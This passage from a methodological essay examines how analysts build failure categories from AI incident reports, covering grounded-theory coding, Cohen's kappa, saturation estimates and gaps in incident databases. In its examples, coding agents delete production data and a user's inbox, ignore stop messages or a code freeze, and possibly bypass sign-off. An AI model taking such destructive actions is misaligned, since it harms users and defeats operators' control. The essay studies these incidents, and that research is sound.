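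Kelle calls the lists a hotchpotch. His more serious complaint about the causal family is that an analyst can't tell which events are causes from the word "cause" alone. Before the PocketOS deletion, Crane created a token, the agent met a credential mismatch, Railway's interface had no confirmation step, and the model chose to delete a volume. Any of these could be coded as a cause, and to choose among them the analyst needs some substantive idea of how such systems fail, which the coding families don't contain.

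The dispute is therefore narrower than its tone suggests. Both sides let the analyst bring concepts for relating codes. Strauss and Corbin prescribe a single scheme for every study, while Glaser wants the analyst to choose from a large stock of concepts to suit the material. Glaser's approach is more flexible, and Kelle thinks experienced researchers benefit from it. But analysts often leave their choice unstated, so readers can't examine it, and saying that the results "emerged" makes it seem that there is nothing to examine. Glaser even wrote that grounded theory "needs no test" because it is concerned with what exists. Kelle suspects that such claims mainly protect a theory from criticism.

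He also thinks that Glaser greatly exaggerated the danger of the Strauss and Corbin scheme. He argues that the scheme is general enough for sociologists of very different schools to use, and that it largely matches the everyday understanding of people acting on purpose. This is a good defence when the subjects are hospital patients or nurses, but a weaker one for AI incidents, because there is no settled everyday understanding of whether a coding agent acts on purpose. A researcher who fills in the "action" row has taken a position on that question, perhaps without noticing.

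Kelle also concedes that the scheme is limited by its origins in a tradition that studies how individuals deal with situations, and he advises researchers interested in larger systems to build their own. An analysis of Kiro centred on one engineer's actions would treat Amazon's reported practice of giving AI tools their operators' permissions as background, whereas a researcher studying how companies deploy agents would want to make that practice central to the analysis.

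### Abduction, vague concepts and corroboration

If categories neither emerge by themselves nor have to come ready-made, we need an account of how an analyst gets from the reports to a category. Kelle offers one that draws on the philosophy of science.

The first issue is the kind of inference involved. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, if all men are mortal and Enoch was a man, then Enoch was mortal. Induction generalizes from observed cases to a rule. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described another kind, *abduction*, which goes from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In his formula, somebody observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

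At PocketOS, a token made for managing web domains was surprisingly able to delete a production database. This would be expected if every token at the hosting company carried full authority over the account, so an analyst has reason to suspect that every token does. The facts constrain this guess, because a useful hypothesis has to explain the deletion. But the analyst also needs an idea from outside Crane's post, that access can be wide or narrow.

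Peirce held that the elements of a new hypothesis are already in the mind and that what is new is their combination. Kelle's examples from sociology fit this. In one, Max Weber explained the business success of Protestant merchants by their religious beliefs. Both topics were familiar, but the connection between them was new.

Abduction explains why researchers need prior knowledge, but not how to keep it from determining their categories. To address this, Kelle uses Karl Popper's notion of *empirical content*, which is roughly how much a statement rules out. People who test hypotheses want as much empirical content as possible, since a claim that rules nothing out can't fail a test, but Kelle argues that people who build categories should usually start with concepts that rule out very little.

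"Role expectations" is one of his examples. The claim that people act according to the expectations attached to their roles has almost no content until someone specifies the roles. But researchers can use the concept to ask which expectations exist in a particular hospital or office, and how people meet or dodge them. The sociologist Herbert Blumer called such terms "sensitizing concepts" in 1954. Ordinary topics such as school, work or family can serve the same purpose.

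For AI incidents, suitable starting concepts might be "permission", "warning" or "handover", which guide the analyst's attention without predicting anything. By contrast, "agents delete data when a long conversation pushes out the user's instructions" is a prediction. It fits Yue's account of her inbox and may be true of other cases, but an analyst who began with it would be tempted to find a lost instruction in the Replit incident, where the reports mention a code freeze but not the agent losing track of it.

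Kelle allows richer concepts. He suggests that "emotional labour", which Arlie Hochschild developed to describe the work of flight attendants, could help someone studying the care of frail old people. The concept has real content because many social interactions involve no emotional labour. The counterpart for AI agents might be the rule of least privilege from computer security, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. An analyst can borrow the rule, provided she also looks for incidents it doesn't explain. For example, it doesn't explain the Railway customer's deletion of the wrong volume, because the customer needed the permission they misused.

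This advice has two difficulties. Kelle acknowledges the first, which is that even vague concepts affect what a coder notices. Someone who codes for actors and purposes may never notice the organization. He suggests trying competing frameworks on the same data and comparing the results, and searching for material that none of the current concepts covers. The second is that vagueness is useful only at the start. The AI Incident Database's software labeled the Antigravity deletion "Lack of capability or robustness", which would be harmless as a search term but is almost empty as a finding, because it is hard to think of a technical failure it would exclude. Kelle expects concepts to gain content as the analysis proceeds, so it is fair to ask which incidents any finished failure mode would exclude.

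The last step is corroboration. An analyst makes a hypothesis to fit certain cases, so its fit with those cases is no evidence for it, and a rival hypothesis may also fit them. Kelle recommends deliberately searching for counterexamples and cites Donald Cressey's earlier study of embezzlers. Cressey supposed that people who violate a financial trust usually see their own circumstances as the only ones that could justify it, and he looked for cases that would disprove this. Grounded theorists can do the same through theoretical sampling. *Using Grounded Theory Method in Information Systems* says such sampling should seek diverging as well as converging evidence.

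In the PocketOS case, one further document, Abdelwahab's reply about narrower tokens, shifted the suspected failure from what tokens can do to which token a customer is likely to pick. The analyst also had to drop half the definition of *no working stop* when trying to apply it to a loudspeaker in the Alexa incident. Under Glaser's approach, neither check was necessary.

### The label without the method

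Many researchers who say they use grounded theory apparently skip these safeguards. Suddaby (2006), in *What Grounded Theory Is Not*, an editorial in the *Academy of Management Journal*, complained that authors often use the term as "a rhetorical sleight of hand". The journal had begun rejecting papers that used the term too loosely. Gurd (2008), in *Remaining consistent with method*, made the same complaint about accounting researchers, who appeared to have applied the label to other kinds of inductive work.

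*The Use of Open, Axial and Selective Coding Techniques*, by Alhassan, Sammon and colleagues, cites a 2012 review by O'Reilly and others, which found that 83% of 126 articles on grounded theory treated it only as a way to code or analyse data. Alhassan and colleagues then went through eight leading information-systems journals and found 209 papers that had used Strauss and Corbin's coding techniques.

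| Coding passes used | Papers |
|---|---|
| Open, axial and selective | 96 |
| Open only | 50 |
| Open and axial | 46 |
| Open and selective | 10 |
| Axial only | 7 |

Fewer than half used all three passes. Even among the 96 that did, Alhassan and colleagues found some vagueness about what the researchers had done. They quote a joke by Sally Thorne about authors whose categories "emerged", as though they had left the data out overnight and fairies had come to organize it. A few pages later, they report that their own concepts "emerged incrementally" through open coding. But they also say plainly that they began with a predefined framework, so a reader can see which part of the analysis they brought with them.

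Open coding alone may produce a good list of failure modes, but coding is the part of grounded theory that does least to keep an analyst from forcing her own categories onto the data. She can label every line of 500 incident reports and still end up with the categories she started with. Two other parts of the method might prevent this: constant comparison, which makes her revise a category when a passage doesn't fit, and theoretical sampling, which leads her to cases she would not otherwise have read. A paper that reports coding passes but neither of these gives little reason to believe that its categories came from the data.

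Authors may also have had reasons to understate the theory they started with. When Levina tried to publish her early papers, she heard that an "in between" approach, combining data and existing theory, was not well accepted in journals. If that was common advice, some published papers will describe their research as more purely data-driven or more purely theory-driven than it was.

### Two empirical tests

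A few researchers have looked for evidence of forcing. Two decades after Glaser's book, Seidel and Urquhart (2013) observed in *On Emergence and Forcing in Information Systems Grounded Theory Studies* that the debate had continued without any empirical evidence that the Strauss and Corbin version of grounded theory leads to forcing. They sampled studies from top information-systems journals that used Strauss and Corbin's procedures, and examined how the researchers had used axial coding and the coding paradigm, and to what effect.

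Seidel and Urquhart found that researchers' use of these procedures was "conscious and deliberative", and that they interpreted the scheme in their own ways and applied it flexibly. Seidel and Urquhart took this to support the view that researchers construct grounded theories through deliberate decisions rather than discover them, and they added guidelines for using the scheme while avoiding preconceptions.

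This is decent evidence that researchers don't apply the scheme mechanically, but weaker evidence that they don't force categories onto the data. A researcher can impose a frame deliberately, and a published paper shows the resulting categories but not what the same person would have found with a different scheme or none. The sample is also favourable, because reviewers at top journals presumably rejected many of the mechanical studies. A direct test would be to give the same material to two groups of analysts, have only one group use the scheme, and compare their categories.

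Armstrong et al. (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, came closer to an experiment, though their question was how far qualitative researchers should be expected to agree. They wrote that no empirical qualitative study had formally examined this. They asked six researchers to identify the themes in the same focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

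The six analysts found much the same themes, which would be unlikely if they had simply imposed whatever categories they liked. But they organized those themes differently, so the categories probably did not simply emerge from the data either.

It is hard to say how far this result generalizes, because Armstrong et al. used only six analysts and one transcript, which recorded a conversation rather than a news report about a machine. In a focus group, a moderator usually asks the questions, which may give every analyst the same basic themes. A journalist may do the same for an incident report by deciding in the first paragraph what went wrong.

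Analysts may also agree because their shared training leads them to force the same concepts onto the data, rather than because the categories emerged from it. Six computer-security researchers, for example, would probably all find an access problem at PocketOS. Kappa, a statistic coders often use to measure agreement, corrects for chance but not for shared training. Distinguishing the two explanations would require analysts from different fields.

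### What the data settle and what the analyst decides

Kelle explains most of this with an example of ten geometrical objects, some big and some small, some rectangular and some circular. A person can sort them by size or by shape. Both are correct, and nothing about the objects favours either. But once the person chooses shape, the objects determine which pile each belongs in. They also determine whether the big ones are mostly round, whichever category the person chooses.

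Incident reports work in a similar way, with more room for error. In the PocketOS incident, the token could delete production data, and in the case of Fowler's eggs, no request for confirmation came. An analyst who coded either fact the other way would be wrong. The data also determine whether a category fails to fit a new case and, given enough incidents, whether wide access and missing confirmations tend to occur together. This substantial part of the claim that categories emerge is defensible.

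The analyst supplies at least three other things, one of which is the unit of analysis. An analyst who counts events will record one failure in Yue's inbox, while one who counts separate breakdowns will record a lost instruction, a command that looped without a pause, and stop messages that had no effect. Choosing the unit also means deciding where the system ends, because a failure of "the AI" may be a failure of the model, the software around it, or the company that set its permissions.

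The analyst also has to choose a level of abstraction. The delivery robot in Chicago reportedly did not detect glass, but it would be equally true to say that it did not detect a transparent obstacle, or an obstacle. A new case can show that a label is too narrow, as Fowler's grocery passwords did with "token too powerful", but it can't show in the same way that a label is too broad, because a broad label still fits. New cases can only reveal differences among the incidents under a broad label, and the analyst has to decide whether those differences matter.

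Whether two failures belong in the same category depends on what the categories are for. An engineer repairing a robot may treat failures caused by glass and fog as different problems because they need different sensors, while an insurer may not care which it was. Neither is distorting the reports, but failure categories made for one may be of little use to the other. Authors are also more likely to leave out the purpose than anything else, because a paper that describes its categories as having emerged from the data has no obvious place to state it.

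How much of a category comes from the data and how much from the analyst depends on the quality of the record. When a report includes logs or a screenshot, the data determine much of the coding. In the Kiro incident, the sources disagree about whether there was a sign-off for the agent to bypass. Descriptions by size and by shape can both be correct, but at most one of the codes is right here. The analyst lacks the evidence to decide between them, so she has to pick one without it or leave the question open.

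## How agreement and saturation are measured

Researchers usually defend a set of categories in two ways. First, they measure agreement between coders, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. For example, an analyst who codes the Kiro outage as "bypasses sign-off" can show that a colleague, working separately, picked the same code. Second, they claim saturation, which means that they read more reports and found no new categories to add. Both defences are useful, though each supports a narrower claim than it may seem to.

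### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether each one belongs in the category *no working stop*. Both say yes to 8 reports and no to 84. They disagree about the other 8, and each coder says yes to 4 of them.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

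They agree on 92% of the reports, which sounds excellent. But each coder says no 88% of the time, and two people who say no that often will agree about most reports even if neither has read them. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of yeses and noes at random. In that case both would say yes to 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144 of the reports and no to 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744 of them, so pₑ is 0.7888. Therefore:

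κ = (0.92 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1312 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.62

The coders' kappa was about 0.62, which means they achieved about 62% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Researchers have no settled threshold for an acceptable kappa. A scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". According to McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, the scale has been cited about 46,000 times, although Landis and Koch called it "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure called alpha, puts the customary minimum at 0.8 and the lowest value for even tentative conclusions at 0.667. Kappa and alpha for the table above are both about 0.62,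 so the agreement is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The figure is also imprecise, since with 100 reports the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.86.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement. Suppose the coders again disagree about 8 reports, 4 each way, but both say yes to only 1 report and no to 91. Raw agreement is still 92%, but kappa falls to 0.16. If they both say yes to 46 reports and no to 46, it rises to 0.84. People sometimes call this the kappa paradox, but for a rare failure mode the low value is warranted, because the coders agreed on only one of the nine reports that at least one of them put in the category. A single kappa for a whole codebook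 can hide low agreement on a rare category, so it helps if researchers publish the counts for each category.

### Agreement after the coders have argued

Coders who build categories from reports rarely agree at first. They typically code a batch separately, discuss their differences, rewrite the definitions, and code another batch. For instance, one coder might put Haberstroh's loudspeaker in *no working stop* because nobody who heard it could turn it off, while the other leaves it out because it had no task. They then add a rule that the system must have been given a task. The next time a device starts up on its own, both coders leave it out, and kappa goes up.

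The higher kappa shows that the rule is clear enough for both coders to follow. It doesn't show that the rule is a good one, since they would have agreed just as well using the opposite rule. It also doesn't show that anyone else reading the same reports would have come up with the category *no working stop*.

If coders calculate kappa on reports they have already discussed, it can't show even that the rule is clear, because they may be remembering what they decided. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* therefore advises researchers to set aside new reports and code them separately before discussing them.

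A stricter test is to give the codebook to people who had no part in writing it. Halpin calls agreement within the original team *internal reliability* and agreement that extends to outsiders *external reliability*. He thinks researchers who want only the internal kind shouldn't calculate agreement statistics, because they risk creating an "illusion of rigor". This seems too strict for a team that only wants to check its own consistency before dividing up the reports, but he is right that readers may take the figure as evidence of more than that consistency. He also notes that when coders meet to settle their differences, the more senior or more passionate one may get her way. If a paper reports "disagreements resolved through discussion", readers can't tell whether this happened.

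Even external reliability shows only that outsiders can learn the codebook. With clear definitions, one pair of outsiders could learn to group the 14 codes from the worked example by what a person could do, and another pair by technical cause. Both pairs might reach a kappa of 0.9, and those scores would give no reason to prefer either grouping.

To find out whether others would have invented the same categories, researchers would have to give a second team the reports without the codebook. The six analysts in the study by Armstrong et al. worked roughly this way. Researchers could compare the teams' results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the teams agree on whether two reports belong together, corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa doesn't directly apply because the teams have no common list of categories. A high score from teams with different training would be much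 better evidence that the reports constrain the categories.

### Whether inductive researchers should use kappa

Some qualitative researchers object to measuring agreement while the categories are still developing. McDonald and colleagues examined papers published between 2016 and 2018 at two conferences on how people use computers and work together through them. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 32 used a statistical measure of agreement or a simple percentage. Among the 44 papers that referred to grounded theory or a "grounded approach", six did.

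McDonald and colleagues conclude that grounded theory "rarely, if ever, requires" measures of agreement between coders. They cite Beki Grinter, who pointed out that none of the method's founding texts specifies such measures, and who regards codes as an interim step toward a theory. On this view, the analyst tests the theory by seeking out new situations, so there is little point in measuring agreement on codes she may soon discard. Two coders may also choose the same code but understand it differently, or choose different codes for reasons that improve the analysis. If they aim for agreement too early, they may lose those differences.

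The psychologists Braun and Clarke make a more basic objection in *One size fits all?*. They distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis, a relative of grounded theory that looks for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. In "coding reliability" analysis, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. "Codebook" analysis also has a structured list but usually doesn't treat agreement as a test of quality. In "reflexive" analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, the codes stay open and researchers use their own perspective to interpret the material. Because reflexive analysis doesn't treat that perspective as a source of error, they call it "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" to demand proof that its coding is unbiased.

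In a second paper, *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke argue that agreement measures show at best that coders have been trained to code alike, often with coarse codes designed to make agreement easy. For example, two people coding the PocketOS incident would almost certainly agree on "deletes data". They would agree less often on "treats deletion as a fix", which explains more but requires a judgement about why the agent acted. A team trying to raise its kappa would be tempted to keep the first code and drop the second.

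Defenders of agreement measures don't think these measures require a single correct reading. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, argue that measuring agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering*, quote O'Connor and Joffe's answer to the philosophical objection, that agreement shows only that researchers with a "common conceptual framework" can reach a shared interpretation. Díaz and colleagues also propose a procedure for measuring agreement during the rounds of a grounded-theory study. The team can then use a low value to find which definitions to discuss, and need not treat it as a failed test. *Intercoder Agreement as a Compass in Inductive Category Formation?* reports that repeated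 measurements, used in this way while forming categories from interviews, were a "good compass" for adapting the work.

This reply succeeds, but accepting it means accepting the point about invention. If agreement depends on a common framework, kappa can't show that the framework came from the data.

The best argument for using kappa on AI incident reports is that researchers often want to count things. McDonald and colleagues themselves recommend a measure of agreement when findings depend on frequencies, when coders divide up the data, or when they apply predetermined codes. They followed this advice in their own survey, where two of them separately judged whether each of 70 papers qualified for inclusion, reached a kappa of 0.85, and then split the remaining papers. The claim that 12% of incidents lack a working stop depends on a frequency, so their advice applies even if the category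 was developed inductively. In the table above, both coders report 12%, but they agree on only 8 of the reports behind that figure.

The objection that coding is interpretive is also weaker for codes that record plain facts, such as where PocketOS kept its backups, than for codes like "treats deletion as a fix", where a disagreement between coders may be worth reporting rather than resolving.

### Two kinds of saturation

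Researchers often claim saturation without explaining how they established it. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) cites a review of 18 health-research articles that mentioned saturation. In 15 of them, the researchers claimed to have reached saturation but did not make clear how they had defined or determined it.

Hennink and colleagues distinguish two kinds of saturation. *Code saturation* is the point at which new material stops adding codes and the codebook becomes stable. *Meaning saturation* is the point at which new material stops adding dimensions or nuances to existing codes. They measured both in 25 interviews with patients at an HIV clinic for American veterans. The interviews were meant to find out why some people stayed in treatment and others dropped out.

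Hennink and colleagues developed 45 codes from 25 interviews. The first interview produced 53% of the codes, and the first nine produced 91%. To test whether order mattered, they shuffled the interviews and estimated that the first nine would still have produced 87% of the codes.

Understanding the codes took much longer. Hennink and colleagues traced nine codes through the interviews and noted each new dimension. "Feel well", a reason for skipping appointments, was complete after four interviews and "time" after nine. "Disclosure", about telling others of the diagnosis, took 17, and "HIV stigma" took 24. New dimensions of "responsibility for health" were still appearing in the last interview. Concrete codes were generally complete after fewer interviews than abstract ones. Codes that first appeared late also tended to be rarer and more abstract, but Hennink and colleagues warn against treating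 them as less important for that reason.

The code "credential allows more than its purpose" developed in a similar way. Crane's post alone suggested a first version, but an analyst who stopped there would have missed what Fowler's and Abdelwahab's accounts added.

The numbers from the HIV study don't apply directly to incident reports. An hour-long interview covers many topics, and the researchers asked each patient about roughly the same ones, whereas a short news story may contain only one or two relevant facts. Also, "91% of codes" means 91% of the codes that the analysts had found after all 25 interviews, so the curve has to reach 100% at the last interview, whether or not a 26th patient would have said something new.

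Braun and Clarke doubt that saturation makes sense for their kind of analysis. If meaning comes partly from the researcher's interpretation, someone can always find more of it. They also suspect that researchers often choose a sample size for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards to justify it. A less sceptical researcher can still use probability theory to help estimate how likely the next report is to need a new category, assuming the existing categories stay the same.

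### The chance of missing a category

Let p be a category's prevalence, meaning the proportion of all reports that belong to it. If an analyst draws a report at random, the chance that it does not belong to the category is 1 − p. The chance that n reports all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Prevalence of the category | Chance that 200 reports miss it | Reports needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
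|---|---|---|
| 5% | less than 0.01% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |

A sample of 200 reports is therefore more than enough to find common failures, but too small to find rare ones reliably. There may be many rare categories, so the chance of missing at least one may be higher than the 13% chance of missing a particular one. If 20 independent failure modes each occur in 1% of reports, an analyst who reads 200 reports will miss between two and three of them on average, and has only about a 6% chance of finding them all.

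One example may not be enough for a coder to recognize a category, because constant comparison requires something to compare it with. If a category occurs in 1% of reports, a sample of 200 has a 40% chance of containing at most one example. Braun and Clarke mention a study by Hagaman and Wutich that required three instances of a theme. The same sample would have a 68% chance of containing fewer than three.

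The analyst doesn't normally know p for a category she hasn't seen, but she can estimate the total prevalence of all the unseen categories together. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is simple:

estimated chance that the next report belongs to an unseen category = categories seen exactly once / reports read

Suppose a coder has put each of 200 reports into one category, and six categories contain a single report. The estimated share of reports that belong to categories she has not yet seen is 6/200, or 3%. If many categories have turned up only once, others of similar rarity probably have not turned up yet. The estimate gives only their combined share, so the missing 3% might be one failure mode or thirty.

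The open coding of PocketOS, OpenClaw and Operator produced 14 codes from 17 pieces of text, and 11 of the codes occurred only once. Treating each piece of text as a draw, the formula estimates a 65% chance (11/17) that the next piece would need a new code. The passages weren't a random sample, so the exact figure means little, but the coding was clearly far from saturation.

An analyst who believes she has finished can also read a further batch and see whether anything new appears. Let u be the combined prevalence of the categories she hasn't seen. The chance of finding none of them in n further reports is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives the largest value that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

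u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a coder reads 100 further reports and finds no new category, she can be 95% confident that unseen categories account for no more than about 3% of incidents. In a collection of 1,500, that could still be 45 incidents. The 3% comes from the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of further reports. It works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

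A small batch that adds nothing new is weak evidence of saturation. Braun and Clarke describe a rule from a 2010 paper by Francis and others, under which researchers conduct ten interviews and then look for three more that add nothing new. Francis and others compared this rule with the 5% significance threshold in statistics. But with n = 3, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%, so the chance that the next interview will contain something new could still be better than even. The bound also requires the researcher to choose n in advance. If she instead keeps reading until three interviews in a row add nothing new, she has even less reason to stop.

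### Random samples and fixed categories

All these formulas treat the reports as independent random draws from the population the analyst wants to describe. Grounded theorists deliberately use theoretical sampling instead, which may turn up a rare category much sooner than random reading would. It may also keep the analyst reading cases that are all alike, and she can't tell from the formulas which has happened.

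News reports are also rarely independent of each other. The AI Incident Database has about four reports for each incident, so 299 reports might cover only 75 incidents. If a failure mode accounts for 1% of incidents, 75 random incidents will miss it 47% of the time, not the 5% an analyst would expect from counting reports. The analyst should count incidents instead, and preferably give similar incidents involving one product less weight than the same number of independent incidents. Even a random sample from a public collection represents only that collection, which may differ from the failures that actually occur.

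The formulas also apply only to fixed categories, because p has no definite value while the analyst is still changing the definition. If she merges the six categories that each contain one report into a single category called "unusual malfunction", the Good–Turing estimate drops from 3% to zero, although she has read no more reports. A broad enough category, such as "the system does something harmful", saturates with the first report.

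Braun and Clarke similarly criticize experiments that claim to find how many interviews are enough, because these generally depend on a stable codebook and similar questions for every participant. One team, led by Greg Guest, acknowledged that saturation would otherwise be "a moving target". Journalists covering AI incidents don't work from a common list of questions. One may ask whether the user had a backup while another doesn't, so a new code may reflect a new question rather than a new kind of failure.

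An analyst can avoid much of this by working in two stages. She first builds the categories with theoretical sampling, revising them as needed. She then freezes the codebook, draws a fresh random sample of incidents, and counts how many don't fit. If she finds none in 300, incidents that need a new category probably make up less than 1% of the collection she sampled. Two outsiders should code this sample and be allowed to answer "none of these", since whoever wrote a category will be tempted to stretch it. Their answers would both test saturation and give a kappa from people who hadn't argued over the codebook.

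### Rare and severe failures

These formulas don't include severity, so a failure that wipes a hospital's records is as easy to miss as an equally rare one that misspells a name. The worst failures may well be rarer, because designers work harder to prevent them and several safeguards usually have to fail at once. At PocketOS, for instance, either a confirmation step or a separate backup alone could have prevented or limited the loss.

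Random samples are most likely to miss rare failures, which can account for much of the harm. Suppose a failure mode makes up 0.1% of incidents, and each case does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary incident. It causes about half of all the harm, but a random sample of 200 incidents will miss it 82% of the time. An analyst who misses it could truthfully report that her categories cover more than 99% of incidents, even though they cover only about half the harm.

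If severe failures matter most, a researcher should sample by severity, for example by reading every report of a death or major loss and only a fraction of the rest. She can then calculate saturation separately for the severe cases. This helps only with failures that have already led to a report. A failure that has not yet happened will not appear in any collection, however many reports she reads.

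## What incident reports record and what they omit

Many AI failures don't appear in public incident collections, and reports of those that do often lack the facts a coder would need to explain them. Coders can only build categories from what the reports contain, so the categories depend on who wrote the reports and what they left out.

### From an event to a database record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI system failed, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. An event with a 50% chance of passing each filter would have less than a 2% chance of passing all six.

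The victim or the company controls the early steps, and either may prefer to keep quiet. Journalists then choose which events to cover. At the AI Incident Database (AIID), contributors choose which stories to submit. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors apparently submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for them. An editor then decides whether each story describes a new incident or one already in the database. At the OECD's monitor, a news service and language models do most of this selecting.

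The filters favor sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who can draw attention to it, such as a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. The framework's hypothetical example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't spoken. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern, so an analyst working from press stories can't develop a category for such failures.

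Incident records also omit details that appear in the press stories behind them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an AIID record alongside two of its source stories. According to the record, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. The stories add that 54 workers needed treatment and that one was in critical condition. One story calls the machine a robot, while the other calls it only "an automated machine", so it is unclear how much AI was involved. The record's description doesn't explain why the machine hit the can, so a coder who relies on it can label the harm but not the failure.

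### One incident or many

Editors also have to decide where an incident begins and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases that made this difficult. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, because many children went into foster care. The editors could treat this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

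Reports of car crashes often omit the technical details that would distinguish, for example, a car that braked unexpectedly on a highway from another of the same model that misread a stop sign, so editors end up grouping such crashes. The AIID has proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. The idea is sensible, but an editor has to know the causes to apply it. An editor who groups a dozen crashes without knowing their causes has already made a category, and an analyst who codes the group as one incident ends up using that category.

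The framework paper shows how much the choice of unit can affect a count. Its test case was conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| What the researchers counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
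| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms described in those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

Almost all of the increase in the last row comes from two AIID entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. All of these counts are far below the framework paper's estimate of about 4 million such conversations in 2025, which is based on OpenAI's usage figures and some strong assumptions.

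General stories like these cause trouble for coding as well as counting. A journalist who writes about "chatbots that encourage self-harm" has already compared several events and named what they share. If an analyst codes the story as though it were raw data, the journalist's category will seem to emerge from it.

### Causes marked "known" or "potential"

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared three incident databases, the AIID, Where in the World is AI? and AIAAIC. The databases tended to record an incident's sector or location but not critical information about its causes, its impacts or the response to it. Turri and Dzombak warned that people who classify incidents oversimplify the data when they rely too heavily on what they can observe, which makes the underlying factors harder to find. They thought that an analyst looking for those factors might need the system's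 inputs and outputs, its training data, and a log of the changes its makers had made.

The AIID's taxonomy of Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is an attempt to work without that information. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, and ask experts to infer it in stages.

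The annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always make clear. She then checks which technologies other annotators assigned to systems with the same goal in earlier incidents. From these and her own technical knowledge, she infers the technology in the new case, and then the likely technical failure. She links each label to the passage that supports it, explains her reasons in a comment, and marks the label as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a potential failure as one that "probably" did.

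A "known" label expresses the annotator's confidence, which may be high even if nobody has investigated the system. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor report, 49% of the labels were known and 51% potential. The annotators assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, so they assigned the most labels to failure causes, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

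GMF resembles grounded theory in that its designers started with no fixed list of failures and anyone can check a label against its passage. But the lookup step makes the labels depend on each other. Suppose an early annotator blames a face-recognition error on "distributional bias", meaning that the training data represented some groups poorly. The next annotator with a face-recognition case will see that label and may well use it again. Twenty incidents could therefore share a potential cause because annotators repeated one early guess. An analyst who wants to count causes should set the potential labels aside or go back to the passages.

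### What an investigator would need

Paeth and colleagues separate facts that outsiders cannot get, such as how a company configured its model, from facts that nobody can recover, perhaps because the system never logged them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that would help an investigator establish why an incident involving an agent happened.

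Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes of incidents under three headings. System factors include the model's training, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. They use this last heading to describe behavior, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

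An investigator would need three kinds of information to decide which factors applied. The table's last column gives examples from the incidents coded earlier.

| Information | What it includes | A question it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and logs from the software around the model | Did Yue's stop messages reach the model while OpenClaw was deleting her email? |
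| System documentation and access | The exact version and settings, a history of changes, and access for running the system again | Would the Cursor agent delete the PocketOS volume again in the same situation? |
| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent got access, and any errors | Did the tools Kiro used require a second person's approval? |

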